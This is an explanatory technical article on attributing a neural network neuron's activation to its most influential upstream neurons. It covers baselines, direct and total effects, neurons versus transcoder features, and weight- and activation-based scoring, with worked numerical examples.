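# Attributing a neuron's behaviour to its most influential upstream neurons

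## Neurons, layers and what upstream influence means

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It is made of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a single number from the numbers in earlier layers, and neurons in later layers use that number. Attributing a neuron's behaviour to its upstream neurons means picking one neuron, the *target neuron*, and working out which neurons in earlier layers, the *upstream neurons*, account for the number it produces. Each upstream neuron gets an *attribution score*, which measures how much it contributes.

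Attributing a neuron's behaviour to upstream neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. People design the training procedure, but they don't specify what each neuron is for, so finding out what activates one takes investigation.

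### What one neuron computes

The number a neuron produces is its *activation*. To get it, neuron $j$ in layer $l$ multiplies the activation of each neuron $i$ in the layer before by a *weight* $w_{ji}$, adds up the products, adds a constant (the *bias* $b_j$) and applies a fixed function to the total:

$$a_j^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i^{(l-1)} + b_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

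The total inside the brackets is the *pre-activation*. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive total unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. After training, the weights and biases are the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input. An upstream neuron with a positive weight excites the target when it is active, and one with a negative weight inhibits it.

Suppose a target has three upstream neurons with activations 2, 0 and 1, weights 0.5, 3 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.2. The products are 1, 0 and −0.4, so the pre-activation is 0.4 and so is the activation. The neuron with the largest weight contributes nothing because its activation is 0 on this input. If the third activation rises from 1 to 3, the pre-activation drops to −0.4 and the target switches off. A small change to any of the three upstream neurons now has no effect on the target, even though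 the increase in the third one switched it off. So neither the size of the weights nor the effect of small changes reliably indicates influence, even in this single-layer example, and real networks have dozens of layers.

### Neurons in image networks

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small block of weights, called a *kernel* or filter, at every position of the picture. This produces a grid of activations called a *feature map*, which shows where the kernel's pattern occurs and how strongly. Each cell of that grid is a neuron in the sense of the formula, but most researchers find this unit too fine. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuron" for a whole feature map, or for a single unit in a layer without kernels. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), a rule-extraction method, also treats each kernel as one unit, which still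 gives hundreds of units in a layer.

The drawback of this convenience is that a map has to be reduced to one number before the neuron can count as "on". Townsend and colleagues add up the absolute values of the map's entries, which preserves how much of the pattern is present but loses where it is.

Upstream influence depends on location, because the link between two feature maps is a small grid of weights. A convolutional neuron's input weights have a width, a height and one slice for each feature map in the previous layer (Voss, Cammarata et al., *Visualizing Weights*, 2021). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examines neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of one orientation. In the 5-by-5 slice linking such a neuron to an earlier, cruder curve detector of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve. Earlier detectors of the opposite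 orientation inhibit the neuron at every point along the curve. An attribution score for one feature map's effect on another reduces this spatial pattern to a single number.

### Neurons in language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, called the *residual stream*. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list is 768 numbers long. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks to it. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and then the *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron; some papers say feedforward network) works on each position separately. The stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda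 and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token representation and the outputs of all the layers so far.

Inside the MLP block, the model expands the stream into a wider hidden layer (3,072 units in GPT-2 small), applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. A *neuron* in a language model is normally one of these hidden units, and its activation is the value just before the projection down. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that the word can refer to one dimension of any activation, but uses it for units in the MLP's hidden layer. The hidden layer is a good choice because its nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the layer can't be freely rotated without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues observe that the whole residual stream can be rotated, along with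 every matrix that touches it, without changing that behaviour, so no single coordinate of the stream is special.

A neuron "reads" from the residual stream by taking the dot product of the stream with its input weights, and "writes" to it by adding its output vector, scaled by its activation. Because layers add to the stream, what a neuron in layer 3 wrote is still there when a neuron in layer 20 reads it, unless something in between has cancelled it. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call *virtual weights*, which measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them.

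Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write this out for a single target neuron $i$:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{s} c_s\,\langle w_i, u_s\rangle + b_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the pre-activation, and $s$ runs over everything earlier in the model: MLP neurons, the outputs of attention blocks, the token's own representation and constants. Each has an activation $c_s$ and an output vector $u_s$, and $w_i$ is the target's vector of input weights. The dot product $\langle w_i, u_s\rangle$ replaces $w_{ji}$ from the simple formula. $Z$ is a normalising factor, the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. The terms in the sum are not fully independent, because an upstream neuron that increases $Z$ shrinks every other term.

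The main difference from the simple formula is the number of terms. A neuron in the last of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has 11 × 3,072 = 33,792 MLP neurons upstream of it, all directly connected to it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) counts about 630 million candidate connections in that model and about 130 billion in the larger Pythia-6.9B, including neurons, attention heads and the input and output matrices. Most of these connections have little influence. Knittel and Pfister found that most of the dot products are close to zero and that the layers just before the target tend to supply more than their share of the relevant units. However, their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

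The sum covers one token position. A neuron active at an earlier token can affect the target only if an attention block carries its effect to the target's position. For this reason, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron at two different tokens as two separate items.

Newer models add a complication. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the neurons of Llama, Gemma and OLMo, which have two vectors of input weights where older neurons have one. In Llama and OLMo the activation is

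$$\mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}},$$

where $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are the two dot products with the stream and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips a little below zero. (Gemma uses a similar function in its place.) A ReLU neuron is either off or positive. A gated neuron can be strongly negative, and then it subtracts its output vector from the stream. "What makes this neuron fire?" therefore splits into two cases, and an upstream neuron that opens the gate may push the activation up or down depending on the sign of the other factor.

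### Three questions that get confused

InceptionV1 has a neuron, in a layer named mixed4c, that responds to cars. According to Olah and colleagues it draws on features from earlier layers to detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. There are at least three things one might want to know about it:

- Which pixels of a given photograph drive the neuron? The answer is a region of the picture.
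- Does the neuron drive the network's output, for instance the score for a type of car? The answer is a number for the neuron itself.
- Which upstream neurons drive it? The answer is a list of neurons, here the window and wheel detectors. This is the question of upstream attribution.

The standard vocabulary makes it easy to confuse attribution to upstream neurons with attribution to inputs. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to the widely used Captum software library, sorts methods into primary attribution (from input to output), layer attribution (from a layer's neurons to the output) and neuron attribution (from input to one hidden neuron). None of these categories covers attribution from one neuron to another. Someone looking for upstream neurons would naturally turn to neuron attribution, but its methods trace a neuron's behaviour to inputs such as pixels.

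A technique that divides the network's output among the neurons of a hidden layer can also be applied to a target neuron, because it needs only a single number to divide, such as the neuron's activation. Cao and colleagues do this with integrated gradients, a technique first developed for inputs and outputs, which they apply between neurons in adjacent layers. The results for the output do not carry over to the target neuron, however, because an upstream neuron can strongly affect the output through routes that bypass the target. A list of the most important neurons for the label "car" therefore cannot replace a list of the neurons that influence the car neuron.

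A related mistake is to confuse what a neuron responds to with the part it plays. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, noted that the synthetic images researchers generate to excite a neuron indicate its function but not its importance. Knittel and Pfister similarly distinguish the semantics of neurons from the mechanics of triggering them.

### One input or many

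The rule-extraction literature calls an explanation local if it covers one input ("on this photograph, these five neurons switched the target on") and global if it covers a whole dataset ("in general, the target depends on these five"). Dhamdhere and colleagues scored filters, both locally and globally, by their influence on an Inception network's output. For any single image, 5 to 10 of the network's 5,484 filters accounted for the classification. Some of those filters, such as one that responds to glare, recurred across images with quite different labels. A dataset-wide list would favour the recurring filters and could miss the one that decided a particular case.

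Averaging can also hide influence altogether. Voss and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions, whichever side the fine texture is on. Certain neurons two layers back excite it in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other. Multiplying out the weights between them gives a single figure for all inputs, in which the two effects cancel, so a strong influence looks like none.

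Knittel and Pfister avoid cancellation by ranking upstream units by how much their contribution varies across inputs. A unit that contributes the same large amount every time therefore scores zero. That seems reasonable for a question about a whole dataset, but someone explaining a single input might want to count that unit. Cao and colleagues work between these two scales, scoring upstream neurons over the image patches that excite the target most. Their scores explain the target's strongest activations better than its moderate ones.

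### Neurons with several meanings

A list of upstream neurons is only useful to a person who can tell what each neuron represents, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no shared visual feature to explain the combination. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar findings by Dreyer and colleagues in the image classifier ResNet50, where one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

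Neurons with several meanings make attribution harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if an upstream neuron with five meanings feeds a target with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A high score then shows that the upstream neuron mattered, but not which of its meanings did. Mixing meanings in this way may save space. Olah and colleagues also followed the car feature from InceptionV1's car neuron into the next layer and found it spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement known as superposition. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

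Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that represent a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Arora and colleagues have since weakened the case for abandoning neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they found that roughly a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and that neurons gave explanations about as compact as SAE features did. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) narrows a grammatical behaviour to 18 neurons in the smaller Pythia-1B. Both results concern a model's output on narrow tasks. They show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each of those neurons has a single meaning.

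### Where the methods came from, and the order of work

Three lines of research contribute to this task. In the 1990s researchers began to extract logical rules from small networks. The methods that Townsend and colleagues call decompositional wrote separate rules for individual neurons, which is in effect upstream attribution. Around 2018 researchers developed scores for hidden units in deep networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance, which measures how much of an input's influence flows through a given unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on a hidden layer, so it could be calculated with much less computation. The third line is circuit tracing, the search for a small set of units and connections that explains a behaviour. It began with image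 networks around 2020 and soon moved to language models, where researchers traced attention heads first, then SAE features, and recently neurons again. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that traces a circuit of MLP neurons, groups them and writes the descriptions automatically.

Whichever line the tools come from, the work goes in roughly this order:

1. Fix the question: the target neuron, the upstream neurons that count as candidates, and the baseline, or reference value, against which to measure a contribution. This includes deciding whether to count only direct effects or also those that run through other candidates.
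2. Give every candidate an attribution score, from the weights, from removing neurons and watching the target, or from gradients and related ways of passing credit backwards.
3. Decide how many of the top scorers to keep, then check that they reproduce the target's behaviour when the remaining candidates sit at their baseline values.
4. Turn the survivors into an explanation. This may be a logical rule (for example "at least three of these five neurons are active") or a set of groups with descriptions and links between them.
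5. Repeat the exercise at another layer, since the rules and descriptions can change with the layer.

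## Fixing the question: the target, the candidate units and the baseline

The question "what drives this neuron?" has no single answer until someone decides what to explain about the target, what to compare it with, which routes of influence to count and which upstream units to consider. A small made-up neuron shows how much depends on these decisions, and it will be useful again later:

$$y = \max(0,\; a + 3b - 2c - 1).$$

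The target's upstream neurons have activations $a = 4$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, so the total is 4 + 1.5 − 2 − 1 and $y = 2.5$. Neurons $a$ and $b$ excite the target, and $c$ inhibits it.

### What to explain about the target

The simplest choice is the target's activation on one input, here 2.5. A more general account has to pool inputs. Researchers often pool the ones that activate the target most strongly, as Cao and colleagues do with image patches, partly because neurons tend to be easier to understand at their strongest activations. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran an automated test of how distinctive a unit's activating examples are, using layer 22 of Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. For the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as features that a separate network had learned for the purpose. The neurons' scores dropped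 noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activation. An explanation of the strongest activations is therefore easier to understand, but it leaves out the weaker ones, which may have different upstream causes.

Gated neurons can also be strongly negative, so the sign of the activation matters too. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. They show that at large activations the neuron is selective for a single direction in the residual stream, which is the sum of its two input weight vectors for one sign and their difference for the other. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the upstream neurons that cause strong positive activations may differ from those that cause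 strong negative ones, and averaging over both signs would mix the two sets.

A logical rule instead needs a yes-or-no target, namely whether $y$ is above some threshold. The choice of threshold affects which neurons get credit. In the example, if $b$ drops to 0, $y$ falls from 2.5 to 1. That switches the target off if the threshold is 2, so $b$ is decisive, but leaves it on if the threshold is 0, so $b$ looks irrelevant.

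Reducing a neuron to on or off also discards information. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced every unit in their small circuits to take one of two values. The circuits could often still do their tasks, though the results were noisy. Some units didn't seem to fit two values. One had three meaningful levels (outside any list, inside a list, and inside a nested list), so an on-off rule would have to merge two of them.

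### Choosing a baseline

The usual baselines for an upstream neuron are zero, its average activation over some dataset, and its activation on a *counterfactual* input, which differs from the original in the respect under study (e.g. "The parent" instead of "The parents"). For the example neuron, each baseline gives a different attribution. Each entry below is an upstream neuron's weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and the baseline.

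| Baseline values of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Target at baseline | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Contribution of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +4 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Average: 4, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual: 4, 0.5, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

With a baseline of zero, $a$ matters most. With the average as the baseline, $b$ accounts for the whole rise in $y$ from 1 to 2.5, because $a$ and $c$ are at their usual values. On the counterfactual input, $c$ is twice as active, so with that input as the baseline, the whole difference in $y$ comes from weaker inhibition by $c$. The three results differ because they answer different questions, and none of them is wrong.

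Zero is easy to use and needs no data, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there's no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a model component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its departure from that average on the current input. Setting the output to zero removes both, while setting it to the average removes only the departure. This explains the first row of the table, where the zero baseline gives $a$ the largest score even though $a$ is at its average of 4 and so carries no information about this input.

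*Ablation* means replacing a unit's activation with its baseline value and running the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage this can do. One is deletion, the loss of information that later computation needed. The other is spoofing, in which false information makes the network respond as if to some other input or puts it in a state that never arose in training. A measure of importance should capture only deletion, so Li and Janson proposed using the constant that harms the model's performance least. They compared it with the usual baselines on GPT-2 small, using a task of completing sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. For the median component, the loss under this constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under average ablation.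 By their argument, the rest of the loss under those two baselines comes from spoofing.

The choice of baseline also changed the ranking of components. The rank correlation with the counterfactual ablation ranking was 0.59 for zero, about 0.83 for the average and 0.91 for the best constant. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so these figures may not carry over to neurons. Zero is also a more natural value for a ReLU neuron, which often outputs zero, than for an attention head. Finding the best constant requires a separate optimisation for each component, which would take a lot of computation with tens of thousands of candidate neurons.

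Counterfactual baselines can also miss important units if their activations are the same on both inputs. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model had to track whether a variable in a piece of Python code held a set or a string. The two inputs in each pair used the same variable name, so every unit that copied the name had the same activation on both and scored zero, although the model can't do the task without those units. Using averages over a broad dataset as the baseline did identify them. However, an average may be a value the neuron never takes, such as 3 for a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10.

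Another option is *resample ablation*, which takes the replacement value from another input, often one picked at random. This keeps the values realistic but gives noisy results, so it requires many draws. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the choice among zero, average and resampled values may change which circuit a researcher recovers from the same model and task.

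For a general question about a target, the average is usually the better baseline to start with. A counterfactual input suits a question about one specific contrast, if such an input exists. When researchers have no paired inputs, as in some of Arora and colleagues' experiments, they can score neurons against zero and still test the selected ones with averages. If the top-ranked neurons change a lot with the baseline, any report of the ranking has to name the baseline used.

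### Direct and total effects

Even with a fixed baseline, an upstream neuron's effect depends on how the rest of the network is allowed to respond. The *total effect* is the change in the target when the upstream neuron moves from its baseline to its actual value and everything in between responds. The *direct effect* is the part that reaches the target without passing through other candidate neurons, and it is measured by holding those candidates fixed.

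Suppose, for this comparison only, that $c$ lies in a layer between $a$ and the target, and that $c = \max(0, a - 3)$. With $a = 4$ this gives $c = 1$, as before. Take $a = 3$ as the baseline and leave $b$ at 0.5:

- With $c$ held at 1, moving $a$ from 3 to 4 raises $y$ from 1.5 to 2.5. The direct effect is +1.
- With $c$ free to respond, $c$ is 0 when $a = 3$, so $y$ starts at 3.5 and falls to 2.5. The total effect is −1.

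So $a$ excites the target directly but inhibits it overall. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives a medical example with the same structure. Researchers suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely, so its indirect effect works against its direct one.

Pearl also shows that a direct effect can depend on the values at which the intermediate variables are held. These values make no difference in a linear system, but ReLU isn't linear. With a baseline of $a = 0$, the direct effect of $a$ is 2.5 if $c$ stays at its actual value of 1. If $c$ stays at its baseline value of 0, $y$ rises from 0.5 to 4.5, so the direct effect is 4. The total effect is 2. An attribution method that reports direct effects therefore has to specify the values at which it holds the intermediate variables.

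In a transformer, nearly every upstream neuron has both direct and indirect effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) notes that the residual stream gives every component a path around the ones that follow it. A neuron in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20 directly, and also by changing neurons in the sixteen layers between them. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which units are candidates. If only MLP neurons are candidates, influence that travels through an attention head still counts as direct.

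In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters prompts that called for a known fact. They compared each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred next word with the effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation had the smaller effect, although they had expected its effect to be at least as large because it also disturbs everything downstream. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more and made up part of the loss, while later MLP layers lowered the score less than before. If the same happens between neurons, a neuron with a large direct effect could look unimportant in an ablation test because other neurons compensate for it.

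The direct effect suits questions about wiring, such as which neurons supply the target's input, while the total effect suits questions about intervention, such as what would happen to the target if a neuron were removed. The terms vary between papers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied these ideas to single neurons in language models, starts from a change to the input text, so influence that flows through a neuron is an *indirect* effect of the input. The same measurement is also the neuron's total effect on the output.

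### Activations or outputs

The last decision is which upstream units to score. Even "the neurons of the MLP block" could mean either the activations in the hidden layer or the coordinates of the vector the block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues tested what difference this choice makes in Llama 3.1 8B.

They used a benchmark of subject-verb agreement with four sentence patterns. Given an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each opening has a counterfactual partner in which the subject switches between singular and plural. The target was the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form. On 300 training pairs per pattern, they scored every unit with integrated gradients, which adds up the target's sensitivity to the unit along a path from the unit's baseline value to its actual value. They kept the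 highest scorers, set all the other units of that kind to their averages, and checked on 40 new pairs how much of the preference survived. They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the selected units. They did this for MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and SAE features for the last three.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed equally well, and the ratio was similar in Gemma 2 2B. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits with zero as the baseline instead of counterfactual pairs.

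Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the hidden layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning that training tends to align meaningful quantities with individual units because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. No such function is applied to the output coordinates. They also suggest that a neuron's output vector spreads its effect over many coordinates, so a circuit of outputs needs many of them to recover it. The distribution of scores is consistent with this hypothesis. MLP activations had more extreme scores than the alternatives, so fewer of them were needed to reach a given total. The top-scoring activations were spread fairly evenly through the model's layers, whereas the top MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

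The experiment's target is a model's choice of verb, so explaining a single neuron would require repeating the experiment with that neuron as the target. But the argument about the privileged basis concerns the upstream units, so it should apply to any target.

### Raw neurons, learned features or a sparser model

Researchers disagree about whether MLP activations are the best units available. The argument against them is that they are polysemantic, which led many researchers to SAEs. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an SAE feature tends to be a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature to another through an MLP block can therefore involve an unmanageable number of neurons, and the result holds only for the input at hand.

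They used *transcoders* instead. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP block, with a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one at the same token is

$$z_i \,\big(f^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot f^{\text{enc}}_{j}\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $f^{\text{dec}}_i$ the vector it writes and $f^{\text{enc}}_j$ the vector with which the later feature reads. Only $z_i$ changes with the input, so the weights alone give a general picture of what feeds a feature. From weights alone, Dunefsky and colleagues found that one feature in GPT-2 small responds to fragments of European surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

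One argument for using raw neurons is that they are the model's own units. A transcoder or SAE only approximates the original, and no feature explains the influence of the difference between the two, the *reconstruction error*. Arora and colleagues add that learned features can be polysemantic in their own ways, and that applying them to a model still in training takes a lot of resources. Knittel and Pfister's sum for a raw neuron also separates into an activation and a fixed weight, as it does with transcoders, apart from the normalising factor.

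Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, from October 2026, strengthen this case. They compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the models the transcoders imitate. Many features turned out to be near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output vectors. These copies were a minority of the features, but in late layers they typically supplied around half of all feature activations or more. The copies were also the more dependable part:

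- The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred in both, in a layer with 20,480 neurons (counting each sign separately). In most of the sizes they tried, more than half of the recurring features were copies of neurons.
- They compared the transcoder's response to small changes in its input with the response of the real MLP block. The similarity was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The copies alone reached the same figure, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. This matters for attribution, since many methods rely on exactly these responses.

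They also tested a model in which only the most active neurons in each layer kept their values. At first, these neurons did worse than transcoders at both reproducing the MLP's output and preserving the model's predictions. After they trained a single linear correction, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders but still reproduced the output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

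Learned features still had some advantages over neurons. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in layer 22, while the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded to red alone. Copies of neurons were also much rarer in early layers. The study covers only models of up to 27 billion parameters, and almost none of them use the mixture-of-experts design common in the largest open models.

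Gao and colleagues avoid the choice by training models with most of the weights forced to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the list of upstream candidates is short. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, uses two MLP neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the second distinguishes single from double quotation marks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights and explains a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary models.

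Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and in the more complex tasks some units are still polysemantic. In a forum post about the work, leogao (2025), the paper's first author, called it unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models this way, and set the goal of a fully interpretable model of moderate size. A sparse model also has different neurons from the model someone may want to explain. Gao and colleagues trained translators between the two kinds of model, and with these they could shift an ordinary model's choice of quotation mark by changing one unit in a sparse model. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

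For a target neuron in an existing model, the remaining candidates are raw neurons and learned features. In later layers, raw MLP activations, split by sign, are the safer default because they need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. Learned features justify the extra training and error in early layers, or when the top-scoring neurons have too many meanings to interpret. When using learned features, it helps to train the transcoder twice and trust mainly the features that appear in both runs.

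## Scoring upstream neurons by their weights and by removing them

The most direct ways to score an upstream neuron are to read off the weight that connects it to the target, or to remove the neuron and see how much the target changes. The example neuron from the previous section has weights of 1, 3 and −2 on $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose activations are 4, 0.5 and 1. With zero as the baseline, its activation rises from 0 to 2.5, so a score with the conservation property should add up to 2.5. Four scores give these results (the last, the Shapley value, averages a neuron's effect over many combinations of the others):

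| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | −2 | – |
| Weight times activation | 4 | 1.5 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Removal | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Shapley value | 2.67 | 0.92 | −1.08 | 2.5 |

By size of weight the order is $b$, $c$, $a$. Every other score puts $a$ first.

### Ranking by weight

In a fully connected layer, the score is the absolute value of the weight. In a convolutional layer, the grid of weights between two feature maps first has to become one number. According to Cao and colleagues, the circuits project on InceptionV1 used the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the grid:

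$$\lVert W_{ji}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{x,y} W_{ji}(x,y)^2}.$$

The norm ignores sign and layout. A 3-by-3 grid with nine weights of 0.3 has a norm of 0.9, and so does a grid with one weight of 0.9 and eight zeros. If the upstream map equals 1 everywhere, the first grid adds 2.7 to the target and the second adds 0.9.

Weight ranking needs no data and no runs of the network, so it is a convenient first look and a useful order in which to try conditions when searching for a rule. However, *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of small weights that are impractical to inspect and account for an unknown share of a neuron's behaviour. Neurons in layers that aren't adjacent have no single weight between them. Multiplying the weights across the layers in between gives a substitute, with the risk of cancellation described earlier.

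A more basic problem is that the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. For any positive number $s$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so we can multiply an upstream neuron's incoming weights and bias by $s$ and divide its outgoing weights by $s$ without changing the function the network computes. *Path-SGD* (2015) criticised ordinary gradient descent for treating the original and rescaled networks differently.

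Applying this rescaling to $b$ with $s = 10$ raises its activation from 0.5 to 5 and lowers its weight from 3 to 0.3, so it still adds 1.5 to the target. The ranking by weight changes from $b$, $c$, $a$ to $c$, $a$, $b$, although the network behaves the same on every input.

The gated neurons in models such as Llama can also be rescaled by a negative number. One of their two dot products multiplies the rest of the activation directly, so multiplying its weights by a negative number and dividing the output vector by the same number leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged. This flips the sign of every weight from the neuron to later ones, so a negative weight alone doesn't show that a gated upstream neuron inhibits the target.

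The scales in real networks aren't random, so how much they distort weight-based scores in practice depends on training. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared each hidden neuron's average weight size with its contribution to accuracy, measured by Shapley values. In networks trained without a penalty on large weights, the correlation was close to zero up to about 50 hidden neurons and rose in larger networks. With a penalty, it was high at every size, especially with the L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to nearly zero.

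They suggest that a network with no neurons to spare uses all of them, whatever their weights. Arbitrary scaling may also contribute, since a penalty discourages lopsided scales. Either way, a weight ranking is more trustworthy in a network trained with such a penalty. However, the experiment measured accuracy on digits, not the influence of neurons on a target neuron.

### Multiplying by the activation

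Multiplying the weight by the upstream neuron's activation removes the arbitrary scale, because $s$ cancels. The product is the amount the neuron adds to the target's pre-activation. In the example, the products add up to 3.5, and the bias of −1 brings the total to 2.5. One run of the network supplies all the activations. In a transformer, the product corresponds to one term of Knittel and Pfister's sum.

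For a whole dataset, the activation needs a summary. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, wanted to delete half the weights of a language model with as little harm as possible. They scored the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of unit $j$'s activations over a sample of text. Deleting the weight changes unit $i$'s pre-activation by $W_{ij}X_j$ at each token, so the square of the score is the total squared change. In effect, it's a removal test that doesn't require removing anything.

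The intact LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.68, where lower means the model predicts text better. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the weights into each unit raised perplexity to 13.41 when weights were scored by size alone, and to 7.26 when they were scored by weight times activation. Size alone is especially unreliable in large language models because a few of their hidden coordinates are about 100 times larger than the rest, so even a small weight on one of those can contribute a lot to a unit's input.

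In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues also compared only weights leaving the same upstream unit, and weight size alone then gave a perplexity of 8.86. Those weights all share the same activation, so it does not affect their ranking. Weight size therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to which targets a given neuron affects most, but it is a poor guide for finding the neurons that most affect a given target, which is the aim here.

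Activation size alone has the opposite fault. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, rescaled the hidden units of a ReLU network by factors between 0.01 and 100 without changing the function it computes. Ranking units by the variance of their activations kept almost unrelated sets before and after rescaling, with an overlap (shared units as a fraction of all units in either set) of 0.35, against about 0.33 for random choice. Multiplying the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights gave identical sets. With a single target neuron, that norm is the size of one weight, and the score becomes the variance of the upstream neuron's contribution, essentially what Knittel and Pfister rank by.

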